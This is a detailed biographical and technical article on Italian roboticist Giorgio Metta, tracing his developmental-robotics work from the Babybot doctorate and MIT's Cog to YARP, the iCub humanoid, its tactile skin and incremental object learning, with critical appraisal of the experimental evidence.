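# Giorgio Metta: from Genoa robotics to scientific director of the Italian Institute of Technology

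## Training in Genoa and the Babybot doctorate, to 2000

Giorgio Metta, born in Cagliari in 1970, is an Italian roboticist and the scientific director of the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia (IIT), a publicly funded research foundation based in Genoa. He is best known for the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot whose development he coordinated. He began his career at the University of Genoa with a doctorate on a robot that acquired its skills in stages, roughly as an infant does.

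Metta's IIT staff profile, *Giorgio Metta*, lists a master's degree with honours (1994) and a doctorate (2000), both in electronic engineering from Genoa. His thesis, *Babyrobot* (Metta, 1999), dates the work to 1996–1999 and gives the field as computer sciences. The two labels may describe one programme, since his labmate Enrico Grosso held a Genoa doctorate in "computer science and electronic engineering".

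The laboratory was LIRA-Lab, the Laboratory for Integrated Advanced Robotics, and its founder, the engineer Giulio Sandini, supervised the thesis. According to Inforte's *Sandini, Giulio*, he studied single neurons of the visual system in Pisa early in his career and visited the neurology department of Harvard Medical School, then returned to Genoa in 1984 and set up the laboratory.

Metta joined LIRA-Lab in 1991 as an undergraduate and wrote his first-degree thesis on visual servoing, the steering of a robot by continuous feedback from cameras. *Robust Visual Servoing in 3-D Reaching Tasks* (Grosso, 1996), which Metta and Sandini co-wrote, describes an industrial arm guided by two fixed cameras. In one experiment the arm brought a pen to a cap that an experimenter kept moving; in another it carried a teaspoon of sugar to a cup in about nine seconds and poured. The method needed no calibration,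 but vision had to correct the arm throughout the movement, about five times a second, and the cameras could not turn to follow anything. The paper ended with a plan for a combined head and arm that would use eye movements in reaching, and Babybot, the robot from Metta's doctorate, fits that description.

### Why let a robot develop

Developmental robotics is research in which robots acquire skills in stages, as infants do, both to build adaptable machines and to test theories of development. Lungarella and Metta still called it an emerging field in *Beyond Gazing, Pointing, and Reaching* (2003). In Metta's view, most roboticists of the 1990s designed a robot in its finished, adult form. He proposed to design only a starting state and the rules by which control would change, and to leave the rest to practice. Babybot's control programs therefore grew while its body stayed the same. He also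 distinguished learning, the acquisition of one particular skill, from development, which sets the order in which skills are acquired.

The engineering argument depends on the size of the search. A robot that divides each of N variables into Q levels and keeps a table entry for every combination needs Q^N entries. Babybot had twelve joints, each with a position and a speed, which makes 24 variables. Even with ten levels each, the table would have 10^24 entries, and a robot that collects its own data by moving could never visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Metta conjectured that useful movements occupy a small region of this space, and that crude early controllers could keep the robot inside it.

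A related argument comes from statistics. A learner with many adjustable parameters can fit almost anything, including the accidents of a small sample. One with few parameters can fit only simple relations, but it needs few examples. Newborns start with little to adjust because their vision is blurred and they can make few movements, so on this account their poor eyesight is an advantage. Metta conceded that a designer who specifies only a system's starting point may find it hard to predict how the system will turn out.

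The work could also help neuroscientists. A wiring diagram of the visual areas of a macaque's brain contains dozens of regions with connections running in both directions, and nobody can work out the animal's behaviour from it. Metta hoped that watching the system develop would make it easier to understand, much as one might learn about cars by visiting the factory. A robot would let researchers test models of that development in a real body with real physics, instead of in a simulation that might leave out something important.

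He had already published both arguments with Sandini and Jürgen Konczak, who studied how infants move. Their 1998 paper, *A developmental approach to sensori-motor coordination in artificial systems*, uses goal-directed reaching as its example. Konczak contributed data from a study with other colleagues that had followed nine infants from 4 to 15 months of age. The size of their joint torques did not change systematically with age, though the timing did, so weak muscles do not explain why early reaches are so jerky.

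### Learning to look

Babybot was an upper body with twelve degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, usually one per joint axis. LIRA-Lab designed the head, which had five: each camera turned sideways on its own, the two cameras tilted together, and the neck panned and tilted. The arm, an off-the-shelf Puma 260, had six, and the torso had one, which let it rotate. The cameras used a layout that Sandini had worked on since about 1980, with fine resolution at the centre and coarse resolution at the edges, like a retina. Each image had only 64 by 32 pixels. An inertial sensor served as the balance organs of the inner ear, measuring how fast the head turned about the vertical axis.

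At "birth" the robot moved little besides its eyes, and moved them badly. The command to the eye joints was

q̇ = −λCs + n

where q̇ is the joint velocity, s the target's distance from the centre of the image, λ a fixed gain and n random noise. C is a matrix that converts distances in the image into joint angles. It started at zero, so the first movements were pure noise. But every twitch gave the robot a pair of measurements, how far the joint had turned and how far the image had shifted, and from a collection of such pairs it estimated C by least squares. As the estimate improved the noise shrank, and the eyes began to home in on targets.

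This feedback loop was slow and lagged behind moving targets, but it provided training examples for a second controller. Each time the loop centred a target, the robot could record where the target had first appeared and how far the eyes had turned in total. From these examples, the second controller learned to make the whole turn in a single fast jump, called a saccade. In one trial after training, three control steps of 40 milliseconds brought the target within five pixels of the centre. Over 300 recorded trials, with cluttered backgrounds and moving targets, both the average error after a saccade and its spread tended to fall.

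The robot learned to control its neck after its eyes, because a head turn during a saccade contributes to the shift in gaze and makes the recorded example wrong. At first, the robot moved its head only with a very low probability, a setting Metta called the developmental parameter. Once the eyes were reliable, another map learned to convert their predicted final position into a neck turn that left the head roughly facing the target.

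Meanwhile, the robot was also tuning its version of the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which in people turns the eyes against the head's rotation to keep the image from sweeping across the retina. The amount of rotation needed depends on the object's distance, because the eyes sit in front of the neck's axis and so shift sideways as well as turning. For objects between 25 centimetres and two metres away, the eyes may have to turn up to twice as fast as the head. Metta used a neural network that combined the inertial signal with the motion in the image and adjusted the eye command to reduce any remaining image slip. He trained it by turning the torso at random by hand, and the slip for a given head movement roughly halved between the earliest and latest stretches of data he plotted.

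He then tested how much the inertial sensor helped. The robot looked toward targets one metre away and 5, 10 or 15 degrees off centre, with the sensor's signal switched on or off. In the trial he described in detail, the overshoot stayed under 12 pixels with the signal and reached 35 without it, and the image settled after about 25 time steps instead of 55. Over six repetitions, the robot also did better with the signal at all three angles. Metta shared this line of work with colleagues. Francesco Panerai and Sandini had already shown in 1998 that a camera head performed better with an inertial sensor than with vision alone, and Panerai, Metta and colleagues (1999) presented the developmental approach at a conference in Boston in *Learning head-eye-hand coordination*.

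### From looking to touching

For the arm, Metta borrowed a theory from Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi and Emilio Bizzi. They had stimulated points in the spinal cords of frogs and found that many of them produced a pattern of forces pulling the leg toward one particular posture. A few such patterns, added in different proportions, could account for most of the leg's placements. Babybot's motors imitated muscles of this kind. Each simulated muscle pulled its joint like a spring, with a torque of

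τ = −aκ(q − q₀)

where q is the joint angle, q₀ the muscle's resting angle, κ its stiffness and a its activation. Setting the activations fixes the posture at which all the pulls cancel, the equilibrium point, and the arm swings there and settles. Metta kept the springs soft so that people could safely stand nearby.

The arm also had a built-in reflex copied from the asymmetric tonic neck reflex, in which a young baby's head turns to one side and the arm on that side stretches out. For the first reaching experiment, Metta programmed three arm postures, each tied to one direction of the head. These postures kept the end of the arm, which served as a hand, in view of the cameras and away from awkward positions. The robot had to learn everything else about where to put the arm.

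Once Babybot's eyes had settled on an object, the joint angles of its head specified where the object was. Metta therefore had the robot learn a table mapping those angles directly to an arm command, without calculating the object's position in space.

For each reach, the robot turned its eyes and head until the target was at the centre of the image. It looked up the arm command stored for the nearest gaze direction, added a little noise, and raised the activations step by step to spare the motors. Early in training, the arm stopped several centimetres from the target. The robot then left the arm where it was and looked at its hand. The new gaze direction and the command just issued made a correct pair, because that command had brought the hand to the place where the eyes were now pointing. The robot stored the pair, averaging it with any earlier entries for the same direction, and drew the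 arm back to its chest.

A command that misses its target is still a correct example for the place it does reach. The noise also matters, because without it the same target would always produce the same command and the table would gain no new entries.

Metta measured the outcome with two arm joints moving in a plane. The targets were three pieces of card about five centimetres square. For each test, he switched off the learning and the noise and ran at least 30 reaches.

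| Training reaches | Average error (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 15.0 |
| 51 | 39.5 | 12.0 |
| 134 | 28.8 | 8.9 |

The last figure is a little more than the distance from the middle of a card to its edge. The arm overshot one target because the controller did not correct for the arm's momentum, and it fell short of the farthest target partly because of friction. This part of the remaining error had little to do with the table.

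In the full version, three arm joints moved in three dimensions. To keep the table small, Metta reduced gaze to three angles representing distance, left–right direction and height, after finding that three components described 93% of the head's final positions. The table he displayed came from more than 1,000 reaches. In a session of about half an hour, the hand followed the point of gaze until the target went out of range. He published plots of these movements but no table of errors, so the only measured accuracy is for the two-joint case. Metta, Sandini and Konczak (1999) published the reaching work in the journal *Neural Networks* as *A developmental approach to visually-guided reaching in artificial systems*.

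### Did the stages help?

The thesis directly compares learning schemes only once, in a simulation. The task was to drive a point to the centre of a grid of 121 cells. One learner tried random commands and kept those that worked, searching 11⁴ (14,641) combinations of position and command. Another used only simple feedback and had 11² (121) possibilities to explore. A third combined the two: the feedback loop steered the search and supplied the examples, as it did for Babybot's saccades. Over 5,000 control steps, the combined learner outperformed the random one by about two orders of magnitude.

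That is good evidence for letting a crude controller guide a better one. It is much weaker evidence for learning in stages, because the losing method was unguided search, a weak baseline, and no learner in the simulation had to acquire several skills at once or in a different order. Metta also did not report a version of Babybot that practised eyes, neck and arm together from the start. He could have tried this by making early head movements more likely, to see how much worse the eye maps became. The inertial test compared results with and without a signal, so it has no bearing on the order of learning. Metta claimed that the results showed the approach to be feasible, left comparison with other learning methods to later experiments, and wrote in his conclusions that he had offered no formal justification.

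The argument from contaminated examples is a sound reason to train this robot's eyes before its neck. Shortly after the doctorate, Metta, Sandini and colleagues generalised the argument in *Sensorimotor Interaction in a Developing Robot*. They argued that training in stages lets the robot work on one problem at a time, while reflexes control the remaining joints and keep it exploring. They described some elements of their wider theory as "speculative or barely outlined".

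The parallel with infants is also looser than the robot's name suggests. In an experiment by Rachel Clifton and colleagues, young infants reached just as successfully when they could not see their hands. *Learning and Acting in Peripersonal Space*, a 2019 paper on robot reaching, gives this as the main evidence against the view, long held by psychologists following Jean Piaget, that babies learn to reach by watching hand and object together and closing the distance.

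Metta discussed the same experiment in his thesis. Babybot's behaviour is partly consistent with the result, since the robot does not watch its hand on the way to a target, but it must see the hand after each reach in order to learn. Infants may do something similar. *Mapping the feel of the arm with the sight of the object* recounts older observations of babies who glanced back and forth between hand and object in the months before they began to reach, and largely stopped soon afterwards. Work with Babybot could raise the question of whether those glances teach the baby anything, but could not answer it.

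## MIT and the return to Genoa, 2001 to 2005

Babybot had learned to move its hand to where it was looking, but the problem of identifying an object and finding its edges remained unsolved. Metta worked on this problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The CV in Tech Europe's *Giorgo Metta* lists him as a postdoctoral associate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 2001 and 2002. He joined the Humanoid Robotics Group under Rodney Brooks and worked mainly with Paul Fitzpatrick, then a doctoral student.

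Much of the money came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues* (Brooks, 2005), the final report, lists Metta among the postdocs the grant supported. The project aimed to let soldiers instruct robots as naturally as they instruct one another, for instance by showing a robot how to open the fuel tank of a captured vehicle. Metta and Fitzpatrick worked on a much more basic part of the project, using toys on a table.

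### Finding the edge of an object

To pick something up, a robot must determine which parts will move together. *Early Integration of Vision and Manipulation* (Metta and Fitzpatrick, 2002) proposed that the robot find out by poking. The paper's example is a photograph of a cube on a table. One edge of the cube lines up with an edge of the table, the two have similar colours, and the cube has a dark square on its face. A program that follows edges may run the cube's outline into the table's, and one that looks for patches of colour may pick out the dark square as a separate object. People do better, using the shadow and small differences in texture, but even they cannot tell by looking whether the cube is fixed to the table.

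They used Cog, a humanoid upper body that Brooks's group had built. It had 22 degrees of freedom: seven in the head, three in the torso and six in each arm. A spring between each arm motor and the part it moved made the arm imprecise but able to survive collisions. For these experiments the arm ended in a simple paddle, which they called a flipper.

Cog first had to recognise its own arm. The software measured optic flow, the motion of each part of the image, on a coarse grid of 16 by 16 cells, 15 times a second. Cog swung its arm back and forth, and the flow on the arm changed sign at the instant of each reversal. A person waving in the background also creates flow, but is unlikely to change direction at the same moments, and every further reversal makes a coincidence less likely. An earlier experiment on Cog had assumed that nothing but the arm was moving.

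Cog also learned to predict from its joint angles where its arm would appear in the image, because waving the arm before every reach would have been slow. After about twenty minutes of practice, the prediction was good enough for the vision software to use as the starting point of its search.

To reach for a target, Cog converted the direction of its gaze directly into an arm posture:

q̂ = A(θ, φ)ᵀ

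where θ and φ are the sideways and up-and-down angles of gaze, q̂ is the list of six desired joint positions, and A is a table of twelve coefficients, estimated from a few examples. This is the principle Metta had used on Babybot, in a simpler form. A linear formula was enough because every target lay on the same table, within a small area.

The arm then swung out towards the target and, if it met nothing, swept gently around the spot. Cog kept its head still so that the software could detect movement by comparing successive images. Before contact, anything moving had to be the arm or a distraction in the background. At contact, the movement suddenly spread beyond the flipper, and the software treated the newly moving region as the object. In this way Cog separated a yellow toy car from a yellow table.

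The pokes did not depend on what Cog had learned about its arm. In *Better Vision Through Manipulation*, the first version of the work, Metta and Fitzpatrick took the first thing to move in the lower part of the view to be the arm, since every poke started from the same place. The later version looked for the flipper at the highest point of the moving region. The learned map and the poking both worked, but the clean outlines do not show how well the map would have worked for poking.

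Poking also works only if the object is fairly rigid and light enough for the robot to move, and at least part of its movement must be across the camera's view. The robot learns nothing about the outline of an object that is too heavy to move, though it could not have picked that object up anyway. If an object is soft or attached to something else, the region that moves may be only a piece of it or may include its neighbour. Metta and Fitzpatrick saw some merit in this last failure, because it is unclear what should count as one object in liquids and tangled heaps.

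### What Cog learned from poking

By October 2002 Cog was poking objects to learn how they behave. It poked a toy car, a juice bottle, a ball and a cube about 100 times each, from four directions chosen at random. After each contact the software tracked the object for 12 frames and compared its direction of travel with its long axis. The car tended to roll along that axis and the bottle at right angles to it. The ball, which has no long axis, also rolled, and the cube slid. The psychologist James Gibson had called such possibilities for action "affordances".

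Cog was not told which object it was poking, so it grouped the outlines by colour. This was adequate for four objects but fragile. During data collection, a small boy passing by got the robot to poke his baseball cap, and the software grouped the cap with the ball.

To test Cog, the experimenters put the car or the bottle in front of it, and Cog had to make the object roll. The software recognised the object by its colours, estimated which way it was lying (to within 10 to 25 degrees) and chose the poke that usually pushed things in the required direction. In 100 trials Cog made 15 mistakes, 12 because its arm control was imprecise and three because it misjudged the object's orientation. Metta and Fitzpatrick called this a simple qualitative test. They did not report how often a randomly chosen poke would have succeeded, so the score does not show how much the learning contributed. They tested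 Cog only on objects it had already practised with.

In the last experiment, Metta and Fitzpatrick built a rough counterpart to "mirror neurons", cells neuroscientists had found in the monkey brain that fire both when the animal handles an object and when it watches someone else do the same. If something moved near the object, Cog held back its own reach and watched. The software measured how far and in which direction the person had moved the object, then chose whichever of Cog's four pokes usually had the most similar effect. Because it identified the action by its result, it needed no model of a human arm.

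Cog could then imitate what it had seen. It stored the angle between the object's movement and the object's natural rolling direction, and reproduced that angle when the same object reappeared. After a person had rolled the bottle by tapping it from the side, the experimenters turned the bottle, and Cog switched to a backward slap that would make it roll again. Cog also copied a person who pushed the car against its natural rolling direction.

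Metta and Fitzpatrick illustrated these examples but reported no success rate. The method could interpret only actions whose effects resembled those of one of Cog's own pokes, and it required Cog to have handled the object before. They thought watching could not replace acting, because an observer does not know when the other person's movement begins and cannot discover which of its own commands would have the same effect.

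They suggested that infants might follow a similar route, from reaching for objects to handling and then recognising them, but acknowledged that there was very little evidence for this order in the brain. Their work showed only that a robot can learn to separate and recognise some objects without being told in advance what they look like.

The credit is hard to divide between Metta and Fitzpatrick. The link from gaze to arm posture continues Metta's work in Genoa, while Fitzpatrick developed the segmentation and object recognition further in his 2003 doctoral thesis. Many other people built Cog.

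### Babybot and the ADAPT project

Meanwhile, Babybot was learning to push objects, in an experiment that Fitzpatrick, Metta and colleagues describe in *Learning About Objects Through Action* alongside the results from Cog. Over about 70 trials, Babybot approached a toy from four starting positions with the metal stub it had for a hand, and recorded which way the toy moved at the moment of contact. The experimenters then placed a second toy nearby as a goal, and Babybot chose the starting position from which its pushes had usually moved the first toy in that direction.

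Unlike the rolling test, this test included a comparison. In 54 trials with a randomly chosen starting position, the error in the toy's direction ranged from small to very large. With the learned choice of position, the errors clustered towards zero. Metta's colleagues probably contributed more to the pushing experiment than he did. Sandini, Metta and Natale's *Cognitive Development of a Humanoid Robot* cites a 2002 workshop paper, *Learning To Act On Objects*, which Lorenzo Natale, Sajit Rao and Giulio Sandini wrote without Metta.

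Metta was back at the University of Genoa as a postdoc in 2003 and 2004 and became an assistant professor there in 2005. He taught, ran LIRA-Lab with Sandini and coordinated ADAPT (Artificial Development Approach to Presence Technologies), a European research project on the "sense of presence", the perception of oneself as a body in an environment. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the plan was to study how this sense emerges in young children and to build an artificial version in a robot.

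Developmental psychologists in the project observed infants aged 6 to 18 months with objects, their mothers and strangers. From this work the team developed a model in which action comes first and perception last. A baby who reaches for a toy and misses learns that it is too far away, while one who gets hold of it can learn more by shaking or tasting it. In this model, perception of an object builds up over many such encounters.

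The team tested the model on Babybot in two experiments, one on touching objects and one on grasping them. In *Sensorimotor coordination in a "baby" robot*, Metta and Sandini (2007) describe how the robot first explored the shape of its own body, then used the resulting "body schema" to reach for and touch things. Grasping objects then let it build a visual model of each one, which could direct its attention when it later looked for that object. ADAPT also produced a robotic hand with 16 joints but only six controlled degrees of freedom, according to CORDIS's *Artificial Development Approach to Presence Technologies*. Springs linked the joints so that the fingers adjusted to the shape of whatever they closed on.

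Metta made a much larger claim in CORDIS's *BabyBot takes first steps*, which Phys.org carried in May 2006: "Our sense of presence is essentially our consciousness." The experiments do not support this. They showed that a robot can learn to separate objects from their background by touching and grasping them, which it could do whether or not it had any experience of being present. They also do not favor ADAPT's model over other theories of perception that allow that handling an object helps one to see it. Metta said the model was "not validated" and called it a starting point. The article describes the robot work as a very early proof of principle.

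### The 2003 survey

In December 2003 Metta and Sandini published a review of the field with Max Lungarella, who worked in Japan, and Rolf Pfeifer of the University of Zurich. *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003) started from engineers' failure to design flexible intelligence by hand. Almost all living things develop, and the four took this as a sign that development is the main reason organisms adapt so much better than machines. Like Metta in his thesis, they wanted designers to supply only a starting point. Another reason they gave for testing theories of development on robots was that a researcher can disable part of a robot's senses to study a disorder, which would be unethical with a child.

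Development is common in living things, but this does not show that a robot would benefit from it, because an animal that begins as a single cell has to develop whether or not this makes it more adaptable. Experiments have to settle the question, and the survey includes one that compares learning with and without stages, which Metta's thesis had not done. Lungarella and Luc Berthouze had a small humanoid learn to swing like a pendulum. When it could use all its joints from the start, its body was less likely to settle into a rhythm with its surroundings, and its swinging was easier to disturb. When some joints were locked at first, a steady swing could emerge. The finding supports learning in stages, but only for one motor skill on one robot.

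Lungarella and colleagues reviewed 29 studies, counting only work with real robots that addressed a hypothesis about development. Eleven dealt with social interaction, such as imitation or following another's gaze. Few went beyond looking, pointing and reaching. Only one concerned navigation, and none concerned walking or other locomotion. Researchers had also paid too little attention to touch, to the materials of the robot's body and to physical growth. The authors said the field's success would depend on whether anyone built truly autonomous "baby robots" and whether such robots yielded predictions that studies of living subjects confirmed.

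### YARP

All these robots needed more computing power than a single machine of the time had, so researchers spread the work over several computers, with one program reading the cameras, another finding objects and another moving the arm. YARP, short for Yet Another Robot Platform, is the open-source software that lets such programs exchange data.

In YARP, each program names its connections, such as "/camera", and a central directory matches each name to the right computer's address. If the camera program moves to another machine, the others can still find it under the same name. Programs can also stop and restart without bringing down those connected to them, which saves a good deal of time because restarting a robot program may mean resetting the hardware by hand. YARP also provides a common way to control similar devices from different makers, so replacing a motor board need not mean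 rewriting the programs that use it. It does not guarantee exact timing, and researchers must decide which computer runs each program.

YARP began as one of the communication systems on Kismet, an MIT robot head with facial expressions. Kismet ran on a mixture of computers and operating systems, and according to *Software for Humanoid Robots*, the YARP project's own account of its origins, the robot's developers at one point used three incompatible communication systems at once. YARP gradually replaced the others because programmers could add it without disturbing existing code.

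The software therefore began at MIT, and the MIT and Genoa groups then developed it together on Cog and Babybot, as Fitzpatrick, Metta and Natale (2007) recount in *Towards Long-Lived Robot Genes*. They registered it on SourceForge, a public site for open-source projects, in 2002. Metta and Fitzpatrick answered users' questions in the early years, and Natale joined them in developing it.

Player, a similar software project for wheeled robots, had appeared on SourceForge a year before YARP. Fitzpatrick and colleagues later judged that either could have been built as an extension of the other if one had matured in time. Brooks reported that six MIT platforms were using YARP by mid-2004, and it was also in use in Europe. RobotCub, the European project to design the iCub, began that September with Metta, Sandini and David Vernon as joint coordinators, and YARP became the robot's software.

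## The iCub, IIT and the Plymouth chair, 2004 to 2019

RobotCub had two aims: to build a child-like humanoid that any laboratory could use, and to study how cognition develops. According to its *Final Activity Report* (2010), the project began on 1 September 2004 and ran for 65 months. The European Commission funded it under the Sixth Framework Programme, and the total came to €8.5 million. LIRA-Lab coordinated the eleven European partners, which were ten universities or research institutes and one company, Telerobot of Genoa. IIT joined the project late. Six research centres, three in the United States and three in Japan, acted as advisers.

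Metta and his fellow coordinators, Sandini and Vernon, defined cognition largely as anticipation, the ability to work out what might happen and act accordingly. RobotCub started from the view that a system has to build up its own knowledge by acting in the world, so it needs a body and a period of development. Many researchers held the opposite view, that a mind manipulates symbols, which a designer can supply and which need no particular body. The partners accepted that both positions were tenable.

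Claes von Hofsten, who studied infants at the University of Uppsala, wrote a "road map" of human development for the project with Vernon and the neuroscientist Luciano Fadiga of the University of Ferrara. It covered what infants can do at birth, what motivates them and how they add to what they know, and included tests for the robot. In one, a face appears 30 degrees to the side. The robot should turn its eyes and head together, with the eyes arriving first, and keep looking at the face while the head catches up. By 2010 the partners had working programs for looking, reaching and grasping, but they wrote that it would be "preposterous" to claim they had finished the larger architecture.

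Some of the research involved no robot. In one experiment, Fadiga and colleagues stimulated the part of the brain that controls either the lips or the tongue, just before people heard a speech sound. Stimulating the lip area helped them recognise "b" and "p", and stimulating the tongue area helped with "d" and "t". This is good evidence that the motor system contributes to perception. That idea is behind much of Metta's work, but he did not co-author the study.

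Another experiment, like Cog's with the toy car and bottle, studied how objects behave when a robot acts on them. A robot grasped, tapped or touched balls and boxes of several sizes and colours, and a program worked out which properties affected the outcome. It found that colour made no difference, while shape affected how an object moved when tapped. This method could relate an object's behaviour to its shape and size, whereas Cog had learned only how particular objects behaved.

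### A robot the size of a child

In *iCub* (2007), Tsagarakis, Metta and colleagues described the robot's first complete body. They aimed for a robot 90 centimetres tall, weighing less than 23 kilograms, with the build of a two-and-a-half-year-old child. The prototype was 94.5 centimetres tall. By 2010 the robot was about a metre tall and weighed 22 kilograms, and its makers compared it with a child of three or four. IIT has since given its height as 104 centimetres and likened it to a five-year-old.

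The iCub has 53 degrees of freedom: seven in each arm, nine in each hand, six in the head, three in the waist and six in each leg. More than a third are in the hands, because the partners thought handling objects was central to the development of cognition. For the same reason, the designers added a third joint to the waist to extend the reach of the hands, although simulations showed that two would be enough for crawling.

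Each hand has 19 joints but only nine motors. Two motors fit inside the palm, which is 5 centimetres long and 2.5 thick. The other seven sit in the forearm and pull the fingers closed with steel cables that run through the wrist. Springs open the fingers. The thumb, index and middle fingers can move separately, while a single motor bends the ring and little fingers together. Two cameras in the head serve as eyes and move as Babybot's did, so the robot can converge them on a nearby object.

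The designers sized the motors by simulating a crawl and reported that the finished joints fully met the requirements. Their figures support this for the legs and waist but not for the arms. Swinging the shoulder forward required a peak of about 48 newton-metres in a crawl at one cycle per second, and about 40 at half that speed, but the joint they built delivers 34. They noted that a better control program would probably reduce the torque needed, and the iCub did learn to crawl.

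The iCub was modelled on a child because the skills that interested the partners appear in the first years of life, and a robot with a similar body could face similar problems in learning them. Unlike a child, however, the iCub does not grow. In *Lecture 8.5*, a 2015 talk published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Metta also argued that a human shape makes it easier for people to interact with a robot, especially if its eyes move. He added that the engineers had a lot of fun fitting everything into such a small body.

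The partners also could not buy a suitable robot. Honda's Asimo and Sony's small humanoids could walk or gesture well, but their hands could not do skilled work and they had no skin-like sense of touch. Many existing robots were also meant for short demonstrations, whereas experiments on learning can run for days.

### Open designs and what they cost

Anyone may copy or modify the iCub's software and mechanical designs under an open-source licence. The partners treated the 3D computer models of the parts as the hardware's equivalent of source code, because engineers change the models first and then produce the workshop drawings from them. However, the models depended on commercial design programs, and moving them from one program to another lost information needed for manufacture.

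In Inverse's *Researchers are Using Open-Source Robotic Toddlers to Create a Perfect Humanoid*, Metta said that one or two students typically build a university robot on two or three years' funding, and little survives afterwards except the publications. He argued that laboratories with the same robot can repeat one another's experiments and reuse the programs. To distribute the iCub, RobotCub set aside about a quarter of its budget for up to eight copies, at roughly €265,000 each, and gave seven away to the winners of an open competition.

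Each iCub has about 5,000 mechanical and electrical parts. "It breaks often," Metta told an audience in 2015. He wanted it to be as complicated as possible so that researchers could do whatever they liked with it, but he conceded that its high price had limited its spread. His laboratory could build four a year at best. It was always late with construction and repairs, and it could hardly send doctoral students around the world to fix robots. One group tried to build its own iCub from the published drawings and, as far as he recalled, gave up after making part of an arm and perhaps part of a leg.

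In *iCub*, Natale, Bartolozzi and colleagues (2017) listed the faults of the robot's first version. The motor that nodded the head could overheat or prove too weak. Looseness in the eye mechanism caused large errors when the robot used both cameras to judge distance. The feet were too small for the robot to balance easily, and the cables in the ankles stretched. Many laboratories were using the same machine, so they found these problems quickly. The designers then produced a lighter head with about three times the torque and new legs with springs in the knees and ankles.

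Openness helped the software, which 243 people had contributed to by 2017. It did less for the hardware, because the drawings were of little use without a well-equipped workshop and experienced staff. The number of robots therefore depended heavily on how fast the Genoa team could build them.

That number differs in almost every source, mainly because the sources date from different years. In January 2010 RobotCub listed eleven: seven with the competition winners, two with other partners and two in Genoa. Later that year *The iCub humanoid robot* (Metta, Natale and colleagues, 2010) reported twenty deliveries, all in Europe except for one to a laboratory in the United States. In his 2015 lecture Metta counted 28, with two more due that year. The total was 35 in the 2017 chapter by Natale and colleagues and 36 in Inverse's article that December. IIT's undated staff profile of Metta gives more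 than 40. From 2010 to 2017 the number grew by just over two robots a year, about half the best rate Metta had quoted.

### Skin and a margin of safety

The early iCubs had no skin over most of the body. Metta's team expected skin to be easy to add, because touchscreens already detected fingers by measuring capacitance, the ability to store electric charge. But a phone screen is flat and responds only to things that conduct electricity. The team put a soft layer between the sensors and a conducting cover. Pressure from any object, even plastic, pushes the cover closer to the sensors and changes the reading.

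It took three years to make this work. Silicone versions were promising but failed after a couple of months, and the robot had no room for some 4,000 separate wires. The engineers eventually mounted the sensors in groups of ten on small flexible triangles. Each triangle passes its readings to the next until they reach a central unit.

The skin let the robot learn which approaching objects were about to touch it. Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016), in *Peripersonal Space and Margin of Safety around the Body*, took the idea from cells in the monkey brain that respond both to a touch on part of the body and to the sight of something near it. Metta and Fadiga were co-authors. The team treated each triangle of skin, about two centimetres across, as a single sensor with its own record of past approaches. From that record it estimated the probability of a touch:

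P(D, T) ≈ n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

where D is the object's distance, T is the time until contact at its present speed, n₊ is the number of times an object in that situation went on to touch the triangle, and n₋ the number of times it did not. The software smoothed these estimates so that a few examples could also inform similar cases.

The robot first touched its own left forearm with its right index finger 82 times, calculating the finger's position from its joint angles. It then made 45 more touches while its cameras followed a coloured marker on the finger. Finally, a person moved a cube and a small ball towards the robot's left forearm 87 times and its right palm 77 times. The training took less than two and a half hours in total.

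The experimenter tested the robot with a toy octopus it had not seen before. Whenever a triangle's estimated chance of contact rose above 40%, the arm moved away at up to 10 centimetres per second. In a session of about 20 minutes, the robot avoided the toy every time. When the team reversed the direction of the movement, the robot reached for the toy with whichever part of its arm was closest.

The learning also corrected for errors in the robot's model of its own body, which misplaced objects by one to three centimetres on most of the triangles tested. An earlier version of the system used only distance, and the arm kept reacting until the object was more than 20 centimetres away. When the system also used time to contact, the arm stopped reacting as soon as the object began to move away.

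These are encouraging results from a small demonstration. Roncone and colleagues did not report how many approaches the test included, and they did not compare their method with a simple fixed rule, such as retreating from anything that comes within ten centimetres. They also gave the robot a model of its body and the position of every sensor in advance.

The experiment copied the way infants are thought to progress from touching themselves to dealing with outside objects, but it did not test whether that order helps. The maps learned from the cube and ball started blank, so the self-touching contributed nothing to them. Metta's doctoral work on Babybot had not answered that question either.

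### Learning a new object without starting again

By 2015 a person could show the iCub an object, say its name and have the robot recognise it later. But each new object could mean retraining the program on every image it had seen, which takes longer as a robot gains experience. Grasping was less reliable than recognition, and with some objects the robot succeeded only about 65% of the time.

Camoriano, Pasquale and colleagues (2016), in *Incremental Robot Learning of New Objects with Fixed Update Time*, offered a way round this, which they presented at a robotics conference in 2017. Metta was the last of the six authors. An existing neural network turned each image into a list of d numbers, and a much simpler program learned to assign those lists to objects. Its weights W come from the formula

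W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where each row of X describes one image, Y records which object it shows, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that discourages extreme weights. The program does not need to keep the old images. It stores only the two products, XᵀX and XᵀY, and adds the contribution of each new image to them. For a new object it adds a column to the second product.

The computation per update is proportional to Td², where T is the number of objects. It is therefore "fixed" regardless of how many images the robot has processed, but it grows with the number of objects.

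A second difficulty is that a program with hundreds of images of each old object and only a few of the new one will tend to ignore the new one. A common remedy is to give the rare examples more weight during training, but the weights change with every image, so the program has to start again each time. Camoriano and Pasquale's team instead multiplied each object's column of W by

(k / kₜ)^α

where k is the total number of images, kₜ is the number showing that object, and α sets the strength of the correction, from none at 0 to full at 1. This step comes after the expensive part of the calculation, so it adds little work.

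They tested the method on recorded images of 28 objects that a person had shown to an iCub. They trained the program on 700 images of each of 27 objects, then on a few images of the last. The table shows the percentage of test images of the last object that the program recognised.

| Images of the new object | No correction | New method | Reweighting and full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
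| 10 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 23.7 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| 100 | 39.1 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| 500 | 89.3 | 94.8 | 93.8 |

Accuracy over all 28 objects stayed between about 78% and 80%, so the robot learned the new object without forgetting the old ones. The correction made the most difference when there were few images, though the result from a single image varied widely between trials. The new method was not always better than full retraining. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with ten examples of the new digit, retraining recognised 49.5% and the new method 25.1%.

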